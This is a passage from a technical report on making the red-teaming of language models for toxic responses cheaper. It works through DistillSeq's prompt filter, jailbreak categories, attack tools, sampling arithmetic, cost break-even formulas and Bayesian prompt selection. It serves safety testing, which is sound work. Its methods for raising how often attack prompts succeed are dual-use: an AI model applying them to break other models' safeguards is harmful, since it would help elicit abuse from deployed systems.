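For new projects, they recommend human labels where possible, or open models with a fixed version and calibrated scores. Anyone using a language model as a judge should also publish its settings and instructions. They have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, which could help a tester measure how a new judge differs from Perspective. But the scores contain Perspective's errors, so they are mainly useful for comparison with past research.

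A tester could also label responses with a general classification service. Mynavi News' *Google、判断・分類向け「Gemini Decisions API」公開 1リクエストで最大1,000問* (2026) describes one that Google opened on 11 November 2026. It takes yes-or-no questions about a text and returns a probability for each. It charges $0.10 per million input tokens and nothing for output, and OpenAI sells a similar service at the same price. Judging 40,000 prompts and responses of 300 tokens each would cost about $1.20, plus the tokens used for the question. These services are not specifically for toxicity, so a tester would have to check them against human labels first. They are also proprietary, so they could recreate the dependence that made Perspective's closure a problem.

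Whichever judge the tester chooses, it makes sense to save the full text of every response so the tester can relabel the responses with a new judge without querying the target again.

### How many responses to take per prompt

If a prompt draws a toxic response with probability $\rho$ each time, the chance of getting at least one in $N$ attempts is

$$1-(1-\rho)^N.$$

Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026), in *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models*, measured how quickly this grows in practice. They took 100 prompts from each of four sets of harmful requests and sent them repeatedly to four open chat models. A classifier based on Mistral 7B judged the responses. Averaged over the four sets, the share of prompts with at least one unsafe response was:

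| Target | 16 responses | 64 responses | 1,024 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 21.0% | 42.8% | 88.3% |
| Llama 2 13B | 48.3% | 77.3% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 67.3% | 86.8% | 99.3% |
| Qwen3 14B | 44.5% | 73.5% | 98.8% |
| Average | 45.3% | 70.1% | 96.5% |

Sampling 16 responses per prompt would have left more than half of the prompts recorded as safe, yet nearly all of them eventually drew an unsafe response. After 1,024 responses per prompt, the share of prompts that had drawn an unsafe response was lowest for Llama 2 7B on the AdvBench prompt set, at 73%, compared with only 9% after 16 responses.

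The prompts also differed widely in how often they elicited toxic responses. If every prompt had the same $\rho$, the share that had elicited at least one would have risen from 45% after 16 responses to 91% after 64. It rose to only 70%, so some prompts must elicit toxic responses often and others very rarely. A filter could usefully learn this difference, but labelling prompts by whether they ever elicited a toxic response would erase most of it.

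These figures concern harmful requests rather than toxic language, and the set-up made failures more likely because the researchers added a random suffix to each prompt to vary the responses. Newer and larger models may also take more attempts to fail. Qwen3 32B gave an unsafe response to only 15% of the AdvBench prompts within 64 attempts, and to 56% within 1,024.

#### Turning several responses into one label

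DistillSeq takes ten responses per prompt and labels the prompt toxic if more than six are toxic. This table gives the chance that a prompt gets a toxic label under three rules, assuming a perfect judge and independent responses:

| Chance that any one response is toxic | One response | More than six of ten | At least one of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | Almost zero | 10% |
| 10% | 10% | Almost zero | 65% |
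| 30% | 30% | 1% | 97% |
| 50% | 50% | 17% | 99.9% |
| 70% | 70% | 65% | Nearly 100% |
| 90% | 90% | 99% | Nearly 100% |

Under DistillSeq's rule, a prompt that gets an abusive response three times in ten is nearly always labelled "not toxic". The filter then learns to reject such prompts, although a tester would consider a 30% chance of abuse a serious fault. If the test takes only one response per prompt, a group of these prompts would have a hit rate of 30%, which is higher than GPT-4's unfiltered rate in the same paper.

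A strict majority protects against a noisy judge if the judge's errors are random. Suppose a prompt never draws a toxic response and the judge wrongly flags 7.7% of responses at random. If one flagged response in ten is enough for a toxic label, the prompt has a 55% chance of getting one. Under DistillSeq's rule, the chance is less than one in 500,000. A majority doesn't help if the judge wrongly flags responses because of a word that appears in all ten.

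The same arithmetic makes very large samples hard to interpret. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless response in a thousand and its errors are independent, then with 1,024 responses per prompt it would mark 64% of prompts whose responses are all harmless as failures. Some of the failures in the last column of the table by Hajra and colleagues could therefore be false alarms.

A better label for training a filter is often the share of toxic responses itself. If $y$ is that share and $q$ is the filter's predicted probability, the usual training loss, called cross-entropy, is

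$$L = -\left[y\ln q + (1-y)\ln(1-q)\right].$$

For a single prompt, the loss is lowest when the filter's prediction $q$ equals $y$, the fraction of responses labelled toxic. If three responses in ten are toxic, training moves the prediction towards 30% rather than zero. Labels from a single response have the same effect on average, so a tester who can collect 40,000 responses may prefer to take one for each of 40,000 prompts instead of ten for each of 4,000. The individual labels would be noisier, but the filter would be trained on a wider range of prompts.

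#### Looking for unusual responses

Sampling 1,024 full responses per prompt takes a lot of computing time, so Hajra and colleagues developed a faster method. It first generates only the first 64 tokens of 1,024 responses. It then selects a smaller group of texts that are plausible for the model and differ in meaning, and extends those. After further rounds of selection, 16 or 64 responses remain for the model to finish.

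With 16 finished responses, the method found an unsafe response for 83% of prompts on average, compared with 45% for ordinary sampling. With 64, it found one for 96% of prompts. This was nearly as many as ordinary sampling found with 1,024 responses, and it took 8% to 29% of the time. The researchers left the judge out of the selection because a search guided by a judge would tend to miss the kinds of failure the judge does not recognise.

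Selecting responses that are unlike the others is useful for finding rare failures, but labels from the selected responses should not be used for training without some correction. Refusals tend to be alike, so unsafe responses will usually make up a larger share of the selected responses than of those a user would encounter.

### How DistillSeq builds its filter

DistillSeq (2024) is a complete example of a filter trained on a target model's responses. The paper estimates that its method cuts the cost of testing about fivefold.

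The researchers began with the half-sentences from *RealToxicityPrompts*, which the paper calls malicious queries. Aligned models seldom respond to these with toxic text, so the researchers combined them with jailbreak prompts, texts written to get around a model's training. They took six jailbreak prompts from a public website, choosing the two with the most votes from each of three kinds. One kind asks the model to play a role, another disguises the task as something else, and the third claims to give the model special permissions.

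The researchers labelled a prompt toxic if more than six in ten of GPT-3.5's responses to it were toxic. They assembled a training set of 2,000 prompts labelled toxic and 2,000 that were not, and a test set of 1,000 different prompts.

Next they trained four small models, BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and ERNIE, to predict the label. These models had already learned from large amounts of text, and they classify text rather than write it. Training used cross-entropy loss and took about an hour on one consumer graphics card. The paper calls this knowledge distillation, which means training a small model to copy a large one. Distillation often uses the large model's probabilities, but GPT-3.5 is closed and provided only text, so in practice this was ordinary classifier training.

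The filter's input is the malicious query without the jailbreak around it. This makes scoring simple, but the filter's predictions are only valid for the six jailbreaks used in training. If the developer trains the target model to resist them, the labels will be out of date even if the queries are just as offensive.

#### The effect of a balanced training set

Using equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic prompts gives the small model plenty of examples of both. It also means that the filter's scores are too high for a pool where failures are rare. If the filter gives a prompt a score of $s$ after balanced training, and the pool has a base rate of $b$, then the corrected probability $p'$ satisfies

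$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{s}{1-s}\cdot\frac{b}{1-b}.$$

If 1% of the prompts in the pool are toxic, a score of 0.9 from a filter trained on a balanced set corresponds to about an 8% probability that a prompt is toxic. This assumes that the scores were accurate probabilities for the balanced set and that toxic and non-toxic prompts in the pool resemble those in training. Correcting for the base rate doesn't change the order of the prompts, so it matters only if the tester uses the scores as probabilities or sets a fixed cut-off.

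Balancing also becomes difficult as targets improve. If 20% of prompts produce failures, a tester has to label about 10,000 prompts to collect 2,000 failures. At Fable 5.1's failure rate of 0.47% on harmful requests, the tester would have to label more than 400,000.

#### Writing new prompts

DistillSeq has two ways of producing candidates. The first swaps phrases between existing queries. A program splits each query into its grammatical parts and estimates how much each part $t$ contributes to the filter's score:

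$$I_t = \frac{F(S)-F(S_{\setminus t})}{\text{length of } t}.$$

Here $F(S)$ is the filter's score for the full query and $F(S_{\setminus t})$ is its score without that part. Dividing by the length favours short phrases with a large effect. The program replaces the most influential parts with parts of the same grammatical type from another query, for example one verb phrase with another, so the result stays readable.

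The second method uses Vicuna-13B, an open chat model. The researchers trained it further on *RealToxicityPrompts*, then showed it three malicious queries at a time and asked it for new ones of similar length, tone and theme.

Both methods start from the kind of text the filter was trained on, which should make their output easier for the filter to assess. In the phrase-swapping method, the filter also influences which queries are created. If it doesn't detect that a phrase is likely to cause a failure, the program is less likely to choose that phrase for swapping.

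### How well the filter predicts failures

On the 1,000 test prompts, the trained models agreed with the labels based on GPT-3.5's responses 91.9% to 94.0% of the time, with DeBERTa the highest. Before training, agreement was between 44% and 56%, about what guessing would give on a balanced set, so the training worked on prompts of this kind.

Agreement was much lower in a second experiment, averaging about 70% with 4,000 training prompts. The researchers labelled 1,000 toxic texts from the same dataset directly from GPT-3.5's responses, a method they considered closer to real testing. The gains in agreement from more training data shrank, from 28 percentage points for the first 2,000 prompts to 1.6 for the increase from 8,000 to 10,000.

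The target's randomness may account for much of that drop. If a prompt draws a toxic response 70% of the time, even a filter that predicts this probability exactly can correctly predict whether a single response is toxic only 70% of the time. When many prompts draw toxic responses only some of the time, agreement stays low however good the filter is. A fairer test would take the prompts to which the filter assigns a 70% probability and check whether about 70% of them draw toxic responses.

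The researchers then tried a new dataset of 1,000 Wikipedia comments that human reviewers had rated for toxicity. They trained filters for GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Vicuna-13B and Llama-13B. DeBERTa had the highest average agreement, 66.65%, with results ranging from 64.8% for GPT-4 to 68.5% for GPT-3.5.

Yang and colleagues suggest that the filters had overfitted their training data, and also mention the randomness of the targets. That randomness deserves more weight than the comparison with 94% suggests. For GPT-3.5, the four filters averaged 69% on the new data, almost the same as the 70% they reached on familiar data with labels taken directly from the responses. The two causes are hard to separate because Yang and colleagues don't make clear whether the labels for the Wikipedia comments came from one response or ten.

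#### Why agreement can mislead

An agreement of 66.65% is difficult to interpret without the base rate. If 20% of prompts are failures, a filter that always predicts "not toxic" agrees with the labels 80% of the time and finds nothing. With recall $r$, base rate $b$ and a share $f$ of other prompts that pass, agreement is

$$rb + (1-f)(1-b).$$

Very different filters can have the same value. These invented examples all have a base rate of 20%:

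| Filter | Recall | Other prompts that pass | Agreement | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 36.7% | 66.7% | 35% |
| B | 20% | 21.7% | 66.7% | 19% |
| Always "not toxic" | 0% | 0% | 80% | No prompts sent |

Filter A finds most of the failures and raises the hit rate well above the base rate. Filter B has the highest agreement but is slightly worse than choosing prompts at random.

The paper doesn't report the base rate for the Wikipedia comments, but its results for untrained models suggest that one label is much more common than the other. For GPT-4, one untrained model agreed with the labels only 13.4% of the time. On a balanced set, a model that guesses would agree about half the time, however often it guesses "toxic". If the untrained model's answers were unrelated to the labels, agreement could be this low only if one label applied to at most 13.4% of the prompts. Always choosing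 the more common label would then give at least 86.6% agreement, compared with 64.8% for DeBERTa after training.

The same reasoning gives at least 83% for each of the other targets, where the best trained filter reached between 68% and 72%. This is an inference, since an untrained model can also be wrong in a systematic way. But it makes the paper's reported improvement of about 40 percentage points look less impressive, because much of that improvement may have come from the filter no longer predicting "toxic" for nearly everything.

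### What the hit rates show

The hit rate matters more to a tester than agreement does. With DeBERTa as the filter, the average hit rate across the two prompt generators rose from 31.5% to 58.5% for GPT-3.5 and from 21.4% to 50.7% for GPT-4. The gains for Vicuna-13B and Llama-13B were similar.

They also applied the filter to prompts from other methods, including random word replacement, a more careful word-substitution method called TextFooler, and several published jailbreak tools. It raised the hit rate every time. To compare these gains, it helps to calculate how many times as likely a failure is to pass the filter as another prompt. If $h$ is the hit rate, this ratio is

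$$\frac{r}{f} = \frac{h/(1-h)}{b/(1-b)}.$$

The following hit rates are averages over the four targets, and the last column is calculated from them:

| Source of prompts | Hit rate without filter | Hit rate with filter | Approximate $r/f$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random word replacement | 1.48% | 40.35% | 45 |
| TextFooler | 14.43% | 38.15% | 3.7 |
| Phrase swapping | 23.73% | 49.78% | 3.2 |
| Vicuna-13B | 32.00% | 58.25% | 3.0 |
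| JailbreakingLLMs | 13.33% | 39.03% | 4.2 |
| GPTFuzzer | 17.88% | 36.88% | 2.7 |

The three other tools also have ratios of about 3 to 4, but random word replacement has a ratio of 45. This may be because replacing words at random produces a lot of nonsense, which a filter can easily reject. If so, the rise from 1.48% to 40.35% mainly shows that the filter can clean up a poor set of prompts. It is weaker evidence that the filter can predict which of two sensible prompts will work.

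The random-replacement figures also leave it unclear how the researchers ran the comparison. For Llama-13B, the unfiltered hit rate was 0.8%, or 8 failures in 1,000 prompts. If the filter had selected from those prompts and the outcomes had stayed the same, at most 8 failures could have passed, and 8 or fewer failures among any whole number of prompts cannot give the reported hit rate of 39.5%. The filtered result must therefore come from other prompts or additional responses. If 1,000 prompts passed the filter, for example, 395 of them were failures, and finding that many at a base rate of 0.8% would have required at least 49,000 candidates.

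The paper does not report how many prompts passed, or recall, so its hit rates leave open how many failures the filter missed.

The ratio depends heavily on the cut-off, as *AutoRed*'s more recent verifier shows. The earlier estimates for GPT-4o give a ratio of about 200 if the tester sends only prompts that score 5 or 6, and about 7 if the tester sends every prompt that scores at least 1. DistillSeq's ratio of 3 to 4 could therefore reflect a weaker filter, a looser cut-off, or a harder set of prompts.

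#### Settings and newer targets

The results also depend on the target's temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it picks words. With prompts from Vicuna-13B, GPT-4's hit rate was 52.9% at a temperature of 1 but 5.4% at 0, where the model nearly always picks the most likely word. If a tester collects labels at one temperature and tests at another, the filter could predict far too many failures. Labels should come from the target with the same temperature and system prompt as in the test.

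DistillSeq's targets date from 2023, and its jailbreaks were already popular online at the time, so a tester should not expect the same hit rates from current models. Even if $r/f$ stayed at about 3.8, its value for GPT-4, the filter would raise a base rate of 0.47% to a hit rate of only 1.8%. To reach a 50% hit rate from the same base rate, failures would have to be more than 200 times as likely as other prompts to pass the filter.

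## Working out whether the filter pays

A higher hit rate means fewer queries per failure, but the filter also adds work. The tester has to label responses and train a model before the first test, then score every candidate and generate extra ones to make up for the failures that the filter discards.

### The cost of finding one failure

Let $g$ be the cost of generating one candidate prompt, $c$ the cost of scoring it with the filter, and $t$ the cost of sending it to the target model and judging the response. As before, $b$ is the base rate, $h$ the hit rate and $r$ the recall.

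Without a filter, every candidate costs $g+t$, and the tester goes through $1/b$ candidates, on average, for each failure. The cost per failure is

$$C_0 = \frac{g+t}{b}.$$

With a filter, the tester sends only $1/h$ prompts per failure, which costs $t/h$. But only a share $br$ of the candidates are failures that pass the filter, so the tester has to generate and score $1/(br)$ candidates to find one:

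$$C_1 = \frac{t}{h} + \frac{g+c}{br}.$$

Leaving set-up costs aside, the filter saves money when $C_1$ is less than $C_0$, which is the same as

$$t\left(1-\frac{b}{h}\right) > g\left(\frac{1}{r}-1\right) + \frac{c}{r}.$$

The left side is the saving on queries, and the right side is the extra work of scoring candidates and replacing the failures the filter misses. With perfect recall, both methods need the same number of candidates, so the $g$ term disappears.

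Scoring the prompts is often the smallest expense. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Pricing* listed a small embedding model at $0.02 per million tokens, so embedding 100,000 prompts of 200 tokens each would cost $0.40. A simple classifier could then use the embeddings to score the prompts. Scoring them with a stand-in model costs more.

### When low recall costs money

The first section's invented pool had a base rate of 1%. One filter had a recall of 60% and a hit rate of 10.8%, and a stricter one had a recall of 20% and a hit rate of 28.8%. If a query costs one cent and scoring is free, the cost per failure is:

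| Cost of generating one candidate | No filter | Recall 60% | Recall 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $1.00 | $0.09 | $0.03 |
| 0.1 cents | $1.10 | $0.26 | $0.53 |
| 0.5 cents | $1.50 | $0.93 | $2.53 |
| 2 cents | $3.00 | $3.43 | $10.03 |

The stricter filter finds failures for less money than the looser one only when generating a candidate costs less than about 2% as much as a query. Above about 24%, the stricter filter costs more than using no filter, because the tester must generate 500 candidates for each failure found, compared with 100 without a filter.

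*AutoRed*'s verifier shows the same effect with real data. On the earlier estimates for GPT-4o, sending only prompts that score 5 or 6 takes 1.3 queries and 344 candidates per failure, while testing everything takes 59 queries and 59 candidates. Ignoring the cost of scoring, the strict cut-off saves money only if generating a candidate costs less than about a fifth as much as a query. Sending every prompt that scores at least 1 takes about 10 queries and 85 candidates per failure, which saves money if a candidate costs less than about 1.8 times as much as a query.

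Producing candidate prompts can easily take a lot of compute or money. Perez and colleagues generated their questions with a model as large as their target. Hiring people to write prompts costs even more, and some search methods run several drafts through the target to produce each prompt.

An existing dataset is the opposite case, because its prompts cost nothing. Low recall then hardly affects the cost per failure, but the formula assumes that the tester can always get more candidates. In a fixed pool of 100,000 prompts with 1,000 failures, a tester using the stricter filter can find at most 200 failures, however much they spend.

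### The break-even number of failures

If the filter costs $S$ to set up, it pays for itself after

$$K = \frac{S}{C_0 - C_1}$$

failures. Often most of $S$ is the cost of labelling. Suppose the tester labels with $N$ queries to the same target, and generating and scoring candidates costs next to nothing. Then $S = Nt$, the saving per failure is $t(1/b - 1/h)$, and the price of a query cancels:

$$K = \frac{N}{1/b - 1/h}.$$

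A price cut that applies equally to labelling and testing doesn't change the break-even point, but paying different rates for the two does. Labelling suits batch processing, where the provider returns results later at a discount, because the tester can choose all the prompts in advance. Labelling at half price and testing at full price would halve $K$.

### DistillSeq's fivefold saving

Yang and colleagues base their claim of a fivefold saving on a test of GPT-4. They spent about $300 reproducing 17,000 jailbreak attacks from another team's study and got 121 violations. With DistillSeq, they got the same number from 240 queries, for about $4. Adding $48 for 4,000 training labels and $0.35 for an hour on a rented graphics card brought the total to $52.35.

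The two tests used different prompts. The reproduced attacks had a hit rate of 0.7%, while the hit rate for DistillSeq's filtered prompts was about 50%. But DistillSeq's prompts already worked 21.4% of the time on GPT-4 without a filter, so most of the improvement came from better prompts.

The fairer comparison is between DistillSeq's prompts with the filter and the same prompts without it. Yang and colleagues don't make this comparison, so what follows is a recalculation from their figures. Without the filter, the hit rate is 21.4%, so finding 121 violations takes about 565 queries. The filter saves about 325 of those queries, worth about $5.40 at the price they paid, but costs $48.35 to build. The whole test would have cost about $9.40 without the filter, so on this comparison the filter made it more than five times as expensive.

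The filter would be worthwhile in a larger test. Finding a failure takes 4.67 queries on average without the filter, at a hit rate of 21.4%, and 1.97 with it, at a hit rate of 50.7%. The filter therefore saves 2.70 queries per failure, which offsets 4,000 labels after about 1,480 failures.

Even this estimate may favour the filter too much, because the $48 covers one response per training prompt and DistillSeq's labelling rule requires ten. Ten would cost $480, more than the $300 test that DistillSeq was supposed to undercut, and would raise the break-even point to about 14,800 failures. If the tester also took ten responses per prompt in the test itself, testing costs would rise tenfold too, and the break-even point would return to 1,480.

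Yang and colleagues budget 300 tokens for a labelling query and 500 for a test query, which favours the filter. They don't explain the difference. With those budgets and one response per label, the break-even point is about 1,070 failures.

The result also depends on where the prompts come from. These are their hit rates for GPT-4, with the last two columns calculated for 4,000 single-response labels:

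| Source of prompts | Without filter | With filter | Queries saved per failure | Break-even failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word replacement | 1.7% | 37.2% | 56.1 | 71 |
| HouYi (attack tool) | 1.9% | 5.3% | 33.8 | 118 |
| FuzzLLM (attack tool) | 5.9% | 16.3% | 10.8 | 370 |
| TextFooler | 10.7% | 42.1% | 7.0 | 574 |
| Phrase swapping | 18.9% | 48.5% | 3.2 | 1,239 |
| Vicuna-13B | 23.8% | 52.9% | 2.3 | 1,731 |

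A filter breaks even soonest on prompts that rarely produce failures. For HouYi, it breaks even after 118 failures have been found, even though the filtered hit rate is only 5.3%, because finding each failure without the filter takes more than 50 queries. The table leaves out the work of generating candidates, which depends on the filter's unreported recall. At a base rate of 1.7%, even a filter that missed no failures would need 59 candidates to find each one.

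#### How many labels to buy

Labeling more training prompts makes a better filter, but each extra batch helps less. Yang and colleagues chose 4,000 training prompts. They estimate that finding 10,000 failures in GPT-3.5 would cost $82.35 with that number, compared with $91 with 2,000 and $92.80 with 6,000.

That choice is right only for a large test. Their totals imply a running cost of about 0.75 cents per failure with the smaller training set and 0.5 cents with the medium one. The medium set costs $16 more, so it saves money only if the tester wants more than about 6,500 failures. Elsewhere they price 2,000 labels at $8 rather than $16, which would lower the threshold to about 3,200.

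#### Failures found while labelling

Labelling the filter's training prompts also finds failures, because labelling a prompt takes the same query and judgement as testing it. Counting the labels only as overhead therefore understates the filter's value. If the training prompts are a random sample of the pool and each gets one response, $N$ labels turn up $Nb$ failures, as many as testing $N$ unfiltered prompts would. At a base rate of $b = 21.4\%$, 4,000 labels would turn up 856 failures, and the filter would start saving queries with the 857th.

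This is a strong argument for filtering in general, but it doesn't show that filtering was worthwhile in the GPT-4 example. DistillSeq's balanced training set contains 2,000 failures, more than 16 times the 121 in the comparison. A tester who wanted 121 failures would have found them early in the labelling and had no reason to train a filter.

These failures also count for less if the tester takes ten responses per label. The break-even point would then be about 14,200 failures, barely below 14,800. If the training prompts come from an old dataset, as DistillSeq's did, the tester may not care about the failures among them.

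Failures that are rare make labelling expensive, but they also make each saved query count for more. If training takes $F$ failures, the tester needs about $F/b$ labels to collect them. Putting that in place of $N$, and giving no credit for failures found on the way, gives

$$K = \frac{F}{1 - b/h}.$$

With 2,000 training failures, the break-even point is about 3,460 failures at DistillSeq's rates for GPT-4, and about 2,700 at a base rate of 0.47% and a filtered hit rate of 1.8%. A filter can therefore save queries even when failures are rare. The obstacle is the number of queries needed to collect the training failures, which is more than 400,000 in the second case.

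Reusing the filter also spreads its cost over more tests. A filter that breaks even at 1,480 failures would do so in the thirteenth test of the size Yang and colleagues describe. Reuse only works while developers leave the target unchanged.

### Prices in late 2026

The price of a short query has fallen since DistillSeq. GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens, and OpenAI still listed it at that price in September 2026. The newer prices in this table come from OpenAI's *Flagship models* and Anthropic's *Pricing*, both as of November 2026. The costs assume, as DistillSeq does for labelling, 200 input tokens and 100 output tokens per query:

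| Target | Price per million tokens, input / output | 4,000 labels | 565 unfiltered queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | $30 / $60 | $48.00 | $6.78 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $22.40 | $3.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $11.20 | $1.58 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 / $10 | $5.60 | $0.79 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.28 | $0.04 |

Anthropic halves these prices for queries sent in batches. It also charges much less for text the model has recently processed, which helps when every query starts with the same long system prompt. For Fable 5.2, 5,000 repeated tokens cost 4 cents at the full rate and 0.1 cents when read from the cache, after a surcharge on the first use.

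At these prices, the tester's time probably matters more than the tokens. With Astra as the target and DistillSeq's hit rates for GPT-4, the filter saves about 1.5 cents per failure. If building the filter takes $500 worth of working time, it would take about 33,000 failures to recover that, on top of the 1,480 needed to cover the cost of the labels.

For the least expensive targets, a filter can make each failure more expensive to find. Yang and colleagues say 5,000 queries to Vicuna-13B take about 160 minutes. At their rental price, that is roughly 0.02 cents per generated prompt, or about 1% of what they paid for a GPT-4 query. A query to Haiku 5.5 costs about 0.01 cents including a low-cost judge, so generating a prompt costs nearly twice as much as testing it. The hypothetical filter with 60% recall would raise the cost of finding each failure by about 12%.

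#### Long reasoning

Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and providers typically charge for it as output. If Astra wrote 5,000 tokens of reasoning per query, the price per query would rise from about half a cent to 21 cents, and 4,000 labels would cost about $820. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives that earlier model a limit of 128,000 output tokens per response, and a response that long would cost $6.40 at the model's price of $50 per million tokens.

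The break-even point for the labels stays at 1,480 failures, since the reasoning makes labels and tests more expensive by the same factor. But it now takes about 900 failures to recover the cost of the working time, instead of 33,000. Generating candidates also becomes a tiny share of the total cost, so low recall costs less money and a strict filter looks more attractive, though it still misses just as many failures.

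A tester could save money by setting the target model to reason less during labelling, but labels collected at one reasoning setting may be wrong at another, as with temperature.

#### Agents

An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, often using tools such as a web browser. Each step adds to the cost of a test. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that compares agents, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, an average of $1.84 each. These runs measured how well agents do tasks rather than whether they write anything toxic, but a toxicity test of the same agents would cost a similar amount to run.

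At $1.84 per run, 4,000 labels cost about $7,400, or about $74,000 with ten runs per label. A filter with DistillSeq's hit rates would save about $5 per failure found, so it would recover $500 of working time after about 100 failures. A filter could therefore save the most when testing agents, but the tester would also risk the most money on labels before knowing whether the filter works.

A filter may not reach those hit rates on agents. Hugging Face describes attempts to shrink benchmarks without changing how models rank, which cut computation 100- to 200-fold for one set of ordinary language-model tests but only 2- to 3.5-fold at best for agents. Ranking models is a different problem from finding failures, but runs that vary a lot would also give a filter noisier labels. Repeating each run eight times to get a reliable result would raise the leaderboard's bill from $40,000 to about $320,000.

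In one comparison from the same article, costs also differed 33-fold between agent configurations on identical tasks. A tester should therefore measure $t$ on a few dozen runs of the actual target instead of using a published average.

*Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* reports that running a model with a given level of ability keeps getting cheaper, while thorough tests of new abilities may cost millions of dollars a year. The case for filtering is therefore strongest for the newest target models and weakest for old or small ones.

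### What counts as a query

These calculations all depend on counting queries the same way with and without the filter. Published counts are a poor guide here. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, tested 20 attack methods and logged the call count that each returned. They warn that these counts may include calls to helper models and judges, so an attack with a count of four didn't necessarily send the target four times as many prompts as an attack with a count of one.

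Helper models, which write or rewrite the attack, can change both the cost and the hit rate. Hong and colleagues ran one attack against the same target with four different helpers. It succeeded on 61% of attempts with Vicuna-13B as the helper and on 27% when the target, Qwen3-8B, was its own helper. With GPT-4o-mini, which refused to help with 12% of the prompts, the attack succeeded on 44% of all attempts, or 50% excluding refusals. $h$ should be 50%, because the refused prompts never reached the target, but the tester still paid for the refusals and should count them in $g$.

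The cost of the judge belongs in $t$, and it can exceed the cost of running the target. In PaperBench, a test in which agents try to reproduce research papers, one attempt at a paper costs about $400. According to Hugging Face, grading that attempt costs $66 with one judge model and about $830 with another. Judging a short chatbot response for toxicity costs far less, unless people do it.

A tester can avoid most mistakes by assigning every expense to one term of the formula:

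| Expense | Term | Easily forgotten |
|---|---|---|
| Generating a candidate | $g$ | Helper refusals, unused drafts, queries to the target during a search |
| Scoring a candidate | $c$ | A stand-in model's responses and the judgements of them |
| Testing a prompt | $t$ | Repeat responses, retries after errors, reasoning tokens, the judge |
| Building the filter | $S$ | Every response behind a label, surplus labels from balancing the training set, working time |

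The log should record calls to the target, the helpers and the judge separately, along with the model settings and the number of tokens. Hong and colleagues treat two results as directly comparable only if the target, attack, defences, prompts, judge and relevant settings all match. DistillSeq's figures of 17,000 attacks and 240 queries are not directly comparable by this standard because the prompts differ. An audit sample also uses queries and finds few failures per query, so the filtered test's total should include it.

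## Selecting which prompts to send

Once the filter has scored the pool, the tester needs a rule for turning the scores into a list of prompts to send. The same scores and budget can give very different lists. Take an invented pool of 8,000 prompts on four topics and a budget of 800 queries. To keep the arithmetic simple, all prompts on a topic have the same score, which is the filter's estimate of the chance of a toxic response:

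| Topic | Prompts | Filter's score | True failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | 1,000 | 0.50 | 30% |
| Politics | 1,000 | 0.30 | 20% |
| Stories | 1,000 | 0.10 | 50% |
| Small talk | 5,000 | 0.02 | 1% |

The filter ranks insults highest, but stories fail most often. This table shows how many prompts each rule would send on each topic, and how many failures the tester could expect:

| Rule | Insults | Politics | Stories | Small talk | Failures |
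|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 100 | 100 | 100 | 500 | 105 |
| Cut-off at 0.2, stopping at 800 | 400 | 400 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Top 800 by score | 800 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 240 |
| Top 200 within each topic | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 202 |
| In proportion to score | 400 | 240 | 80 | 80 | 209 |
| Updated after 160 random prompts | 20 | 20 | 660 | 100 | 341 |

A fixed cut-off doesn't control how many prompts pass. Here, 2,000 prompts score above 0.2, which is more than the budget allows the tester to send, and none score above 0.6. However, the tester can apply a fixed cut-off to each candidate as it arrives, without waiting for the whole pool.

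Sending the top $k$ prompts uses the budget exactly. In this pool it finds more failures than any other rule based on the original scores, but they are all insults, and the tester learns nothing about the stories.

Taking the top $k$ within each topic protects against a filter that misjudges a whole topic. It misses some failures, because a quarter of the budget goes to small talk, which yields only two. Someone also has to define the topics, and the rule doesn't protect against misjudgements within a topic.

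Sampling in proportion to score gives every prompt with a nonzero score some chance of selection, so the tester can later estimate the base rate. The scale of the scores determines how strongly this method favours the best prompts. If the highest score is only twice the average, the method is close to choosing uniformly at random. A tester can favour high-scoring prompts more strongly by sampling in proportion to $e^{s/0.1}$, where $s$ is the score, which makes a prompt scoring 0.1 higher 2.7 times as likely to be sent.

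The last rule updates the filter with the target's own responses. Story prompts produce the most failures among the first 160 prompts, so the tester uses the other 640 queries on stories. But with only 20 results per topic, insults would do at least as well as stories in roughly one test in eight. This rule also produces failures that are nearly all on one topic. A tester who updates the filter therefore needs a way to keep trying unfamiliar prompts and avoid repetition.

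### Bayesian red teaming

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) developed a rule that does both in *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization*, and compared it with choosing prompts at random and with sending the most offensive ones. The models they tested are old, but each test used the same prompt pool, judge and number of queries for every rule, so differences in hit rate come from how the prompts were selected.

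Bayesian optimisation is a way of searching for high values of something that is expensive to measure. Here that is the judge's score for the target's response, which runs from −1 to 1, with anything above zero counting as a failure. The method has four steps:

1. Send 50 random prompts from the pool and record the judge's scores.
2. Fit a model that predicts the score of each untested prompt and how uncertain the prediction is.
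3. Rank the untested prompts by how much they are likely to add, with a penalty for repeating the wording of earlier failures.
4. Send a varied batch of ten from the top of the ranking, record the results and return to step 2.

With a budget of 20,000 queries, steps 2 to 4 run 1,995 times.

#### Predicting the scores of untested prompts

A small pretrained model converts each prompt into an embedding, and sentences with similar meanings get similar embeddings. A Gaussian process then predicts each prompt's score from its embedding. This statistical model treats the scores of any group of prompts as jointly normally distributed, with stronger correlations between prompts whose embeddings are closer.

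The calculation is simple when there is only one tested prompt. Let $\mu$ be the average score the model expects before any testing, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the scores, $y$ the score of the tested prompt, and $\rho$ its correlation with an untested one. The untested prompt then has a predicted score $m$ and an uncertainty $s$ of

$$m = \mu + \rho\,(y-\mu), \qquad s = \sigma\sqrt{1-\rho^2}.$$

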